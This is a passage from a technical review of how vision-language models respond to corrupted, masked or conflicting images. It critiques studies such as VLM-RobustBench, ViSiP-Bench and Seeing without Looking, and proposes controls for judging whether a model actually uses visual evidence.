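Glass blur is a more convincing exception. It lowered Gemma-3-12B's score by 10.7 points at low severity, 8.2 at medium and 5.5 at high, and the low setting was also worse than the high one in the other three model families. The blur settings, rather than the models, may explain this. The paper lists only the smoothing strength for glass blur. If the pixels move equally far at every level, stronger smoothing could hide some of the scrambling and make the "high" setting milder for an image encoder.

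The same caution applies when corruption seems to improve accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B did better than on clean images in 99 of 133 settings (74.4 percent), and Saxena and colleagues take its negative average corruption error as confirmation that it hardly uses the image. However, the average improvement was only about half a point, and all 133 comparisons share one clean run. If the model happened to miss two or three questions in that run that it would usually get right, most of the corruptions would look helpful. The 99 apparent improvements are therefore not independent evidence. Saxena and colleagues themselves say that similarly small improvements averaged over the nine models may be noise.

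Reporting a paired interval for each loss would help, as would checking surprising results on new questions. The new questions matter most for the worst of the 133 settings, because chance tends to exaggerate the largest observed loss.

### Newer and closed models

Stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model from image corruption. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0 percent, against 35.2 percent for the version that answers directly. High-severity upsampling lowered the two scores to 26.9 and 26.3 percent. The reasoning version started higher but lost far more points, so its lead shrank from 14.8 points to 0.6.

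A much larger model shows a similar dependence on the image. GLM-5.3 is a text-only language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues connected it to the image encoder of another model, Kimi K2.6, and trained only a small network of about 50 million parameters between the two. The combination scored 62.89 percent on MMMU-Pro with images and 41.85 percent without, a visual gain of 21.04 points.

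Moderate changes in noise, brightness and saturation did not clearly lower overall accuracy. Lee and colleagues then used 180 questions to choose more severe settings and tested those on the remaining 1,550, which guards against picking a setting that looked harmful by chance. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 lowered accuracy by 21.42 points, and making the image 12 times as bright lowered it by 17.48 points.

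The noise lowered accuracy by about as much as the images had raised it, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of questions. The damage was extreme. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, the noise was ten times as strong as the strongest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench. Multiplying brightness by 12 raises every value above a twelfth of the maximum to the maximum, which turns most of an ordinary photograph white. The result is good evidence that the accuracy gain comes from the content of the images, but it doesn't show where accuracy starts to fall between moderate and extreme damage.

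The evidence on closed models is weaker. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested three of them, along with four open models, on science and mathematics questions. They applied blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping at four levels each, and in a separate test cut away growing parts of the picture from one side. These are some of their accuracies on chemistry questions from the ScienceQA dataset, in percent:

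| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Parts cut away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0 | 53.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open) | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.3 |

Corruption lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 15 points, the largest drop of any model. But it scored 10 points higher with parts of the picture missing than with the whole picture, which suggests that something other than vision lowered its score on whole pictures. On a set of harder chemistry questions, it got none right with clean images and 13.6 percent right with parts missing. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error as the explanation because repeated runs gave the same result. But those runs used the same prompts and method of extracting answers, so a fault in either would have recurred.

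The samples also appear to be very small. The percentages for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 fit 94 questions, so each answer changes accuracy by about one percentage point, and the standard error of Claude's clean accuracy is about 5 points. Gemini's 58.0 percent doesn't fit 94 questions, so it may have answered a different number of them. GPT-4.1's loss of about 5 points is plausible, but these results aren't enough to rank closed models by robustness. VLM-RobustBench requires only images and letter answers, so researchers could run it on the same closed models with far more questions.

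## If the answer stays the same, did the model ignore the image?

Models often give the same answer after their image has been badly damaged. This shows that they ignored the image only if the damage removed the evidence, nothing else pointed to the same answer, and a model that relied on the image would have answered differently. Suppose an experimenter blurs a brown cow and the model still answers "brown". The blurred cow is still brown, other cows in the image may be brown too, and "brown" was the most likely guess even without the image.

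Two 2026 studies rely on unchanged answers of this kind. Zhang damages only the part of the picture the question is about, while *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) usually damages the whole picture.

### Blurring only the relevant part

Zhang first extracts the main noun phrase from the question, such as "spoon" from "Is there a spoon in the image?". An object detector, Grounding-DINO, then draws a box around the best match in the picture, and a segmentation model, SAM, narrows the box to the object's outline. Zhang widens the outline by four pixels and blurs everything inside it with a σ of 20. If the detector finds nothing with a confidence of at least 0.3, Zhang blurs the whole picture instead.

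The Visual Sensitivity Index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions of the clean and blurred runs, computed from the 50 most likely tokens in each. Across six models and three benchmarks, 40 to 97 percent of samples fell below Zhang's threshold of 0.05 and so counted as insensitive. The benchmarks were POPE, MMVP (paired pictures that differ in details a common image encoder tends to miss) and HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams.

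The 0.05 threshold allows fairly large changes. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.93, the index is only about 0.04, although the odds have dropped from 99:1 to about 13:1. The data also have no gap at 0.05 that would make it a natural cutoff. With a threshold of 0.01, the insensitive share for Qwen3-VL-8B drops from 41.5 to 24.5 percent.

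When Zhang blurred the whole picture, only 6.0 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's samples stayed below 0.05 on the index, and the median rose from 0.09 to 2.78. The model's output therefore nearly always depended on the picture in some way. Zhang accepts that the regional index measures which content matters rather than whether the model uses images at all. The 40 to 97 percent is therefore the share of answers that barely depended on the blurred region, not the share given without using the image.

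If insensitivity meant that the model was ignoring the image, the model should make more errors on the samples where it is less sensitive. This was true on POPE, where Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5 percent wrong in the least sensitive fifth of samples and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP the relationship reversed, with 15 percent wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25 percent in the most sensitive.

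### Detecting a blur is not reading the answer

Zhang tested whether the blur was too weak for the image encoder to register. From 100 POPE and 100 MMVP questions, Zhang kept the 83 on which Qwen3-VL-8B had an index below 0.05. For each of the six models, Zhang trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell clean pictures from blurred ones using the encoder's output. The probes were right 72 to 79 percent of the time on pictures not used in training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet the models' top answer token changed on only 2 to 11 percent of the same 83 samples. Zhang concludes that the encoder represents the change but the language part of the model doesn't use it.

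The probe's success at detecting blur doesn't show that the blur removed the answer, or that anything in the encoder's output supported a different one. If the question is about the color of a cow whose flank is 300 pixels across, a blur with a σ of 20 leaves the middle of the flank as brown as before. The encoder's output can then carry both "blurred" and "brown", and the model should still answer "brown".

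Qwen3-VL-8B's change rate of 2.4 percent is also largely a result of Zhang selecting samples on which its output barely changed. With two possible answers, the top answer can flip while the index stays below 0.05 only if its probability on the clean image was under about 66 percent. The other five models are a fairer test because Zhang didn't select on their outputs, and their rates were 6 to 11 percent. But if a blur doesn't affect the correct answer to a question, none of the six models should change its answer.

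Zhang subtracts the change rate from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. Much of this gap comes from chance accuracy. A probe that guessed at random would score 0.50, and subtracting Qwen3-VL-8B's change rate would still leave a gap of 0.48.

The probes did better on a comparison set of sensitive samples, scoring 86 to 91 percent. Zhang uses this to argue that the probes weren't too weak. The difference also suggests that the blur altered the encoder's output less on the 83 insensitive samples, perhaps because the blurred regions were smaller.

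A more informative probe would decode the answer itself. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained probes to read a count from 1 to 9 out of each layer of the language model, using pictures such as an ostrich with three legs. When Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar number instead of the one shown, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer assigned a probability above 50 percent to the number shown in 49.8 percent of cases for the 3B model and 62.5 percent for the 7B model. This is much better evidence of unused information, because the probe recovers what the question asks for. Running such a probe on blurred pictures would show whether the answer had survived the blur.

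### Seven models with most of the picture gone

Lan and colleagues tested seven open models on 300 POPE questions, about 1,150 from A-OKVQA (multiple-choice questions that often need general knowledge) and about 2,370 from MME (yes/no questions about perception and reasoning). They blacked out either the top half of each picture or everything except the bottom-right quarter. In a separate test, they mixed each picture I with random noise N:

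I′ = (1 − p) · I + p · N

At p = 0.75, the original picture contributes only a quarter of each pixel's value. The "no image" condition uses a plain black picture because some of the models don't run without an image.

These are the average accuracies of the seven models in percent, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 (94–98) | 85 (77–90) | 85 (79–92) |
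| Half black | 87 (85–89) | 75 (69–79) | 78 (71–86) |
| Three-quarters black | 78 (76–81) | 68 (64–72) | 73 (66–81) |
| Noise, p = 0.5 | 89 (78–93) | 74 (69–78) | 79 (74–85) |
| Noise, p = 0.75 | 67 (54–75) | 68 (64–73) | 76 (71–81) |
| No image | 51 (50–57) | 46 (38–51) | 53 (50–56) |

Without an image, accuracy on POPE and MME falls to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, and accuracy on A-OKVQA is 46 percent. Lan and colleagues describe all three results as near chance, but A-OKVQA questions have four options, so 46 percent is well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

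Accuracy falls much less when part of the picture remains, and Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on visual detail. On POPE, however, blacking out three-quarters of the picture lowered scores by 17 points, or almost 40 percent of the visual gain, and the stronger noise erased nearly two-thirds of that gain. With that noise, Gemma-3-12B did slightly worse than with a black picture.

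Still, many answers in both studies didn't change. This could happen for at least five reasons other than the model ignoring the image, and each needs its own control.

### Evidence can survive the damage

The share of an image that an experimenter removes can be very different from the share of the evidence needed to answer the question. Lan and colleagues deleted 75 percent of the visual tokens at random, and POPE accuracy fell by only about 3 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. POPE asks whether objects are present, so a few remaining tokens are often enough to answer correctly. If an object covers 20 tokens, the chance of deleting all of them is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, compared with 75 percent for a detail that covers only one token.

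A model may give the same answer because the corrupted image still supports it. To rule this out, an experimenter has to show that the image no longer does. People could try to answer from the corrupted images alone, or a classifier could be trained to do so. If neither can, an unchanged answer must have another source.

The color and shape that survive blurring probably don't explain most of Zhang's result, because covering patches of the picture instead left 42.0 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's samples below the threshold, almost the same share as blurring did. Zhou and colleagues blurred whole pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines were no longer recognizable. Depending on the model, 29 to 48 percent of answers stayed the same at every step. They acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence survives, and even their strongest blur leaves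 broad areas of color.

### The rest of the picture can give the answer away

A baseball glove is easy to guess from a player's pose. To measure how much such clues matter, Lan and colleagues took POPE questions about objects that were present and removed the objects in three ways. They blacked out the object's exact outline, blacked out a whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. These are the percentages of "yes" answers for some of the models:

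| Model | Original | Outline black | Box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

Blacking out an object's exact outline leaves a silhouette, and a glove-shaped silhouette is good evidence of a glove. Using the box instead removes the silhouette, and this lowered the "yes" rate further in every model. Even then, "yes" may be a sensible guess about what the box covers.

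Replacing the object is the best control of the three because it changes the correct answer to "no". Any "yes" is then an error, as long as the edit worked and the scene contains no other example of the object. Lan and colleagues checked the edited pictures by hand and kept 117. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" for 63 percent of them. It may have relied on the surroundings or on a general tendency to say "yes", though a low "yes" rate with a black picture would be evidence against a general tendency.

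Confidence also fell substantially even when the answer stayed the same. With the outline blacked out, the average logit difference between "yes" and "no" fell from 4.56 to 2.20, and the median probability of "yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.92. A single sample with these probabilities would have an index of about 0.06, barely above Zhang's threshold, even though the object was gone.

An image can also have several regions that are each enough to answer the question. If a bus displays its number on the front and the side, covering either one won't change the answer, even though the model may have read both. *AnswerMap* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether part of a picture is sufficient rather than necessary. It shows the model one strip of the picture at a time and asks whether the queried object is in it. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) instead repeatedly searches for influential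 regions until damaging any remaining candidate no longer lowers the probability of the correct answer. But if the two bus numbers fully substitute for each other, damaging one at a time won't reveal either, so the experimenter would have to cover both together.

### The damage can be in the wrong place

When a local blur has no effect, the software may simply have blurred the wrong region. *AnswerMap* shows how much this can matter. The experiment used questions about text in pictures that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. It divided each picture into 64 cells and turned eight of them gray, choosing the cells by different methods:

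| Method of choosing the cells | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| "Yes" probabilities for separate strips | 53.4% |
| Covering each cell in turn | 48.8% |
| Gradient-based relevance | 36.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% |
| Random | 8.2% |

The model, the questions and the size of the area removed were the same throughout. Removing the cells picked using the attention map left 81 percent of answers unchanged, while the strip method left 47 percent unchanged. Even 47 percent is only an upper limit on the share of answers that don't depend on any region of that size, because a better method might find more influential cells.

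Zhang's detector had particular trouble with HallusionBench. It found no confident match for about 19 percent of the samples, and Zhang notes that blurring a region is less informative for charts. HallusionBench usually had the largest insensitive share, so the upper end of the 40 to 97 percent range may partly reflect poorly chosen regions.

The same problem affects Zhang's finding that models tend to be insensitive to the same samples. The average rank correlation between two models' indexes was 0.40, which Zhang suggests is due to similar pretraining of the image encoders. But all six models received images with the same regions blurred. If the detector marked the wrong object in a sample, every model would look insensitive to it.

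Boxes drawn by people would be the most direct control. It also helps to compare regions within the same picture. *Evidence-RL* (2026) compares the loss of support from removing an object with the loss from removing matched regions elsewhere. If removing another region has a larger effect, the experimenter probably chose the wrong region, or the model is using context.

### The correct answer can be "no" either way

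About half of POPE's questions are about objects that aren't in the picture. Blurring part of a picture with no spoon doesn't add a spoon, so a model that uses the picture perfectly should keep answering "no" to these questions after most kinds of damage.

This could account for much of Zhang's result. If the 100 POPE questions in the probe experiment had the usual balance, about 50 of them concerned absent objects, compared with 83 insensitive samples in total. The detector failed to find a match in fewer than 3 percent of POPE samples, so it must have marked some other object for nearly all of the questions about absent objects. If the question is about an absent spoon and the detector marks a fork, blurring the fork should not change the answer. Reporting the index separately for present and absent objects would show how many of the insensitive samples are of this kind.

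A supplement to *Seeing without Looking* separates the two kinds of question. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after blacking out three-quarters of the picture:

| Model | Present, clean | Present, masked | Absent, clean | Absent, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92 | 61 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95 | 58 | 99 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 59 | 99 | 97 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 64 | 98 | 98 |

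Almost all of the accuracy loss is on questions about objects that were present. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall accuracy fell by 20 points, but it fell by 38 points on these questions, where the masking could have hidden the object. Averaging them with questions about absent objects makes the model look about half as sensitive to masking as it is.

When shown a completely black picture, five of the seven models never answered "yes", and a sixth did so once. Their accuracy of about 50 percent therefore comes from almost always answering "no" rather than from random guessing. "No" is also the correct answer for a black picture, so this condition is a poor measure of the language prior on POPE.

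The same default could explain a result from Zhou and colleagues. On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 percent under the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3 percent of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the benchmark giving credit for answers that don't respond to changes in the image. But a model that gradually switches to "no" as the blur increases would produce nearly the same numbers. Its original "no" answers would never change, most of them would be correct, and its accuracy would approach 50 percent.

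They also calculate that random guesses on a yes/no question would match the original answer at all seven blur levels only once in 128 times. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that defaults to "no", which would match every time its original answer was "no".

The simplest control is to use only questions for which the damage should change the answer. Offering "unknown" as an option can also help. Under the stronger noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81 percent of questions and Gemma-3-12B for 78 percent. A forced yes/no choice would have hidden how uncertain their answers had become. The other five models each chose it for at most 16 percent of questions.

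Unchanged wrong answers seem more revealing, since no evidence in the picture supports them, but a low index can't show whether the model failed to recognize an object or recognized it and then ignored it. Zhang found 11 samples on which all three models were confidently wrong and insensitive, including POPE questions where they answered "no" about a clearly visible object. A model that fails to recognize the object would produce the same result, because it would answer "no" both before and after the blur.

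### The prior can agree with the picture

In one example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" when asked what some cows were eating, and it kept that answer as the blur increased. The correct answer was "grains". As the blur increased, the model's explanations shifted from describing the picture to the general association between cows and hay. If the cows had been eating hay, the same behavior would have counted as correct and robust.

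Experimenters can test whether the model ignored the image by asking each question without it and comparing the answers question by question. If the answer that stayed the same under corruption differs from the text-only answer, the model's language prior alone can't explain it, and something left in the corrupted image probably contributed. If the two match, the prior could have been enough to produce the answer.

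A match still doesn't show that the model ignored the clean picture. The picture and the prior may both have supported "brown", so removing one left the other to support the same answer. Separating their effects requires a picture that contradicts the prior, such as one of a blue cow.

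## If the answer changes, did the model use the relevant evidence?

Corruption can change a model's answer by removing evidence the model used or by making the image unfamiliar, so a changed answer alone does not show that the model needed what was removed. Suppose an experimenter covers a brown cow with a black rectangle and the model's answer about its color changes from "brown" to "black". The model may have relied on the cow's coat, which is now hidden. It may also have named the rectangle's color, or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted its processing in a way unrelated to the cow.

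### Lost information or an unfamiliar picture?

Researchers who study image classifiers had already run into this problem when they tried to find out which pixels a classifier relies on. They removed the pixels that seemed most important and measured how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this drop can be misleading. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. Then they trained new copies of the network from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way. These reached 63.53 percent, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed. The original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

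Their method, remove and retrain, applies this to any estimate of which pixels matter. The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network, and checks how much accuracy falls. In a test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the useless features first. Removing those features quickly lowered a fixed model's accuracy, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

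However, retraining produces a different network, which may learn to rely on a clue that the original ignored. The results therefore show what information the damaged images still contain, but not what the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the method favors blurry importance maps. Retraining a current vision-language model from scratch for every corruption would also be extremely expensive.

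In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs without retraining the model. ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, including "maze" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first.

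This made the changes nearly useless for finding important regions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which ranks regions by covering them and measuring how the prediction changes, with eight different fill colors. For ResNet-50, the top regions agreed across colors almost as little as randomly chosen ones. Covering the regions that LIME ranked highest also changed predictions about as fast as covering random regions.

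A small vision transformer did much better when the researchers dropped image patches from its input instead of painting them black. It kept most of its predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and when a prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the old. With part of a flatworm missing, for example, it predicted "sea slug".

Many vision-language models use a transformer as their image encoder, so experimenters could drop patches there too, as long as they do it before the encoder mixes information between patches. Jain and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it's less clear how a shorter sequence of visual tokens would affect a language model.

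### Training a model to look in the wrong place

Two VQA training methods, HINT and SCR, are meant to make answers depend more on the relevant part of the image. They increase a model's sensitivity to regions that people marked as relevant or described in their explanations. This sensitivity is a gradient, which estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if a region's features changed slightly. The methods therefore train for the same kind of effect that corruption experiments measure.

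Both methods raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. The same model without either method scored 40.1 percent. These are the accuracies with them:

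| Regions favored in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The gain didn't depend on the regions. Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to regularization: the extra training goal kept the model from fitting the training data so closely. Training accuracy fell from 84.0 percent to between 69.6 and 75.9 percent. The model partly lost its bias toward answers that were common in training, which helped on a test set where other answers were common. On VQA v2, where the same answers are common in training and testing, accuracy fell from 64.4 percent to between 59.1 and 61.5 percent.

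To test this explanation, they dropped the regions and penalized the model for giving any answer, right or wrong, on 1 percent of the training data. This raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9 percent.

Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether each correct answer was most sensitive to one of the three most relevant regions. Even after training on relevant regions, this was true for only 29.76 percent of correct answers with HINT and 19.78 percent with SCR. Both figures were higher than after training on irrelevant or random regions, so the training did direct the model's sensitivity a little, but that wasn't what raised the accuracy.

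Directing a model to relevant evidence can still be useful. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) point out that the image features these models receive often don't contain the relevant information. When they corrected for this, visual grounding methods could be much more effective. Still, the 2020 experiment shows that researchers need a control with irrelevant regions before they credit a gain, or a changed answer, to the relevant ones.

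### The blue banana

An experimenter can also replace evidence with evidence for a different answer instead of removing it, as with the puppy and goat photographs described earlier. If a model answers "blue" when shown a blue banana, the answer almost certainly came from the picture, because the language prior favors "yellow" and there is no particular reason for a general disturbance to produce "blue".

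*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, from April 2026, gave ten models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colors. At each layer, it converted the internal state of the last token into scores for possible answers, as if the model had stopped there. By the final layer, the color in the picture scored higher than the object's usual color in 58 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model.

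The study's main claim is that, in the remaining cases, the models detect the blue but favor "yellow" when choosing an answer. For each object, the study compared the internal states produced by the unusual picture and an ordinary one. On average, these differed by about as much when the model favored "yellow" as when it favored "blue", with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. In the seven smaller models, linear probes also detected the visual difference a tenth of the way through the network. The probes' confidence was nearly the same whether the model went on to favor the picture's color or the usual one.

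This is decent evidence that the models register something unusual, but weaker evidence that they register "blue". The paper acknowledges that probes trained on specific color labels would be a better test, because the existing probes may have picked up correlated features. Traces of the image editing could be one such feature.

The division into successes and failures is also doubtful for at least one model. By the final-layer scores, InternVL2 failed on 212 of the 493 pictures, but in another test in the same paper, its accuracy was 83.6 percent on 293 of the same pictures. Many of the supposed failures were therefore probably correct answers, and it would not be surprising if the model represented the color well in those cases.

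The study's patching results described earlier come from nine of the models, with 100 pictures each. Inserting states from a run on an ordinary picture, such as a yellow banana, changed most answers from "blue" to "yellow". Inserting only the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while inserting only the text tokens changed at most 2 percent of the answers.

These results show that the states at the image tokens determine the color in the answer. They don't show the prior overriding the image, because the inserted states came from a picture of a yellow banana. A model that faithfully reported those states would also answer "yellow". The study emphasizes that no answer changed in the opposite direction, but nothing in the inserted states supported "blue".

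A banana in a third color would distinguish the two explanations. If the experimenter inserted states from a red banana, an answer of "red" would mean that the answer follows the inserted image, while "yellow" would point to the prior.

The text-token result also conflicts with the repair experiments of Bhutani and colleagues. They found that, from about layer 9 onward, text tokens could repair more than half of the failures in LLaVA-1.5, but here text tokens had almost no effect at layer 12. Different question types (multiple choice rather than open questions about color) or different definitions of the text tokens may explain the conflict.

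Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* that studies with altered pictures rely on the unverified assumption that models can process such pictures properly. They instead asked models to fill in a missing word. In one picture, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the text reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model that relies on the text alone may choose "volleyball".

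They then used yes/no questions to find out what the model had perceived. When Gemma 3 4B kept a wrong text-based answer despite the image, it still recognized in 92.9 percent of cases that the correct item was present, and in 87.5 percent it matched the item to the right people or objects. But it rejected the false match, such as women playing volleyball, in only 16.1 percent of cases, compared with 59.8 percent when the image had corrected its answer.

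This complicates the idea that models see correctly and then fail to use what they see. A model that agrees both that the women are playing soccer and that they are playing volleyball hasn't shown that it perceived the scene correctly. The correct answer to the recognition questions was always "yes", so a general tendency to say "yes" would raise those scores and lower the rejection score.

### Does the model keep the answer it would give without an image?

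Experiments with blue bananas assume that the model expects bananas to be yellow. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that models differ in their expectations. When they asked six models the same questions without images, pairs of models agreed on less than 80 percent of the answers. They also found that models could correctly answer over 15 percent of the items in existing benchmarks of this kind without an image.

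Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, therefore measures each model's expectation separately. It has 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes, each with a four-option question. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114, and the question asks what he wrote. The model first gets the question and options without the picture, along with an instruction to guess if it can't see one. It then gets the same prompt with the picture.

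If the image-free answer is already correct, Ma and colleagues drop the question for that model. The prior adherence rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model keeps its image-free answer:

prior adherence rate = (questions where the answer with the image = the image-free answer) / (questions where the image-free answer is wrong)

Suppose a model gets 100 questions and answers 10 correctly without the image. When shown the image for the other 90, it keeps its original answer 36 times, switches to the correct answer 45 times and switches to another wrong answer 9 times. Its adherence rate, the share of these 90 answers it keeps, is 40 percent, and its accuracy on them is 50 percent. A changed answer doesn't show that the model used the evidence correctly, because in nine cases the image changed the answer to another wrong one.

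Here are some of the results for the 24 models, in percent:

| Model | Kept the image-free answer | Switched to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.2 | 28.8 |

In Ma and colleagues' results, the adherence rate generally fell as model size increased within every model family. The only exception was a rise of 0.15 points between the two largest InternVL3 models. These results contradict their conclusion that larger models are no better at resisting their priors.

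GPT-5.5 answered about 30 percent of the questions wrong, and 87 percent of those wrong answers matched the image-free answer. If it had chosen among the three wrong options at random, about 33 percent would have matched. This is good evidence that the prior shapes the errors. But a model that couldn't read the boy's handwriting would also fall back on 114, so we can't tell from the adherence rate whether the model failed to see the evidence or saw it and overruled it.

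For open models, Ma and colleagues also measure how much adding the picture changes the log-odds of the correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the picture raises the probability of the correct answer, "110", from 0.02 to 0.40, the log-odds rise by about 3.5, even if the model still answers "114".

### Six levels of blur and six of text noise

Whether an answer changes also depends on the strength of the evidence for the alternative. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) measured this by giving models an image and a short passage that supported different answers, such as an image of a blue sky and a passage describing a gray one. Their 2,765 examples cover scanned documents, ordinary photographs and real-world scenes.

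They blurred the image at six levels, with a σ from 0 to 32 pixels, and replaced 0 to 100 percent of the words in the passage with random ones, also in six steps. Combining these gives 36 versions of each example. For each version, they measured the model's preference s as the logarithm of the text answer's probability divided by the image answer's probability. A positive s favors the passage and a negative s favors the image. (They averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage.)

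They also measured the preference with only the passage, with only the image and with neither. The preference with neither is the prior, π. Subtracting it from the preference with only the passage gives the strength of the text evidence, e_T, and doing the same for the image gives e_V. The prediction for both together is

s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π

The weights β_T and β_V express how heavily the model weighs each source when it has both. They stay the same across all examples from a dataset, while the evidence changes with the example and the corruption.

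For Qwen3.5-4B on undamaged real-world scenes, the average text evidence was 4.77 and the average image evidence was −1.65. The weights were 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images, and the prior was −0.10. This gives 2.27 − 1.17 − 0.10, or about 1.0, which means a 73 percent probability for the passage's answer. The model gives images more weight than text but still tends to follow the passage, because the passage states its answer outright. Counting answers alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the model neglects images.

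Barua and colleagues fitted the formula's weights on the 11 versions in which at most one source was damaged, then predicted preferences for new examples in the 25 versions in which both were damaged. The formula explained 80 to 86 percent of the variance in three of the four main models and 69 percent in Gemma3-4B. Assuming instead that the model follows only the source it is more confident about lowered the explained variance by 22 to 35 percentage points. The models therefore seem to combine the two sources instead of picking one.

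Whether the answer changes at a single corruption level doesn't show how much visual evidence the model has lost. Suppose the image and a text passage support different answers, and the model gives the image's answer when their combined contribution is negative. If the image contributes −3 and the passage contributes 2, the total is −1 and the model gives the image's answer. A blur that halves the image's contribution moves the total to 0.5 and changes the answer, even though half of the image's contribution remains. If the passage had contributed only 1, the same blur would have removed just as much visual evidence without changing the answer. Ordinary VQA has no passage, but the model's prior can compete with the image in the same way.

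Testing at several levels also shows how quickly the evidence disappears. On scanned documents, where answers depend on fine details, a σ of 2 was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the answer in the image to the one in the passage. The shift was more gradual on the other two datasets.

The researchers also tested the weights on other kinds of damage, blacking out pixels instead of blurring them and rewriting the passages to support their answers less clearly. The old weights predicted the new preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones. This makes it less likely that the weights merely reflect something peculiar to blur. But the researchers measured the image evidence again under the new damage, so any disturbance that affects the image-only answers would count as a change in evidence.

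The method also considers only two answers, so it would miss a shift toward a third answer caused by blur. When the models reasoned about the same conflicts presented as multiple-choice questions, their choices matched the measured preference 75 to 82 percent of the time, excluding cases where the choice depended on the order of the options.

### A design for one question

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model uses a cow's coat to answer "What color is the cow?" Without an image, the model answers "brown". The experimenter therefore chooses a photograph of a black cow beside a fence, so that the prior and the picture support different answers. The model then gets the question in five conditions:

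- **Clean image.** The photograph is intact.
- **Cow covered.** A patch of multicolored noise hides the whole cow. Blur would leave the color visible, and a plain gray patch might prompt the answer "gray".
- **Fence covered.** A patch of the same noise, with the same size and shape, hides part of the fence and none of the cow.
- **Cow replaced.** An image editor swaps in a white cow. The experimenter also has the editor swap in another black cow, to check that editing alone doesn't change the answer.
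- **No image.** The model gets only the question.

Here is what some possible patterns of answers would support:

| Clean | Cow covered | Fence covered | White cow | No image | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | brown | black | white | brown | The coat determines the answer, and the model falls back on its prior without it. |
| black | brown | brown | white | brown | The model uses the coat, but covering any area disturbs it, so the covered-cow result is not evidence of this. |
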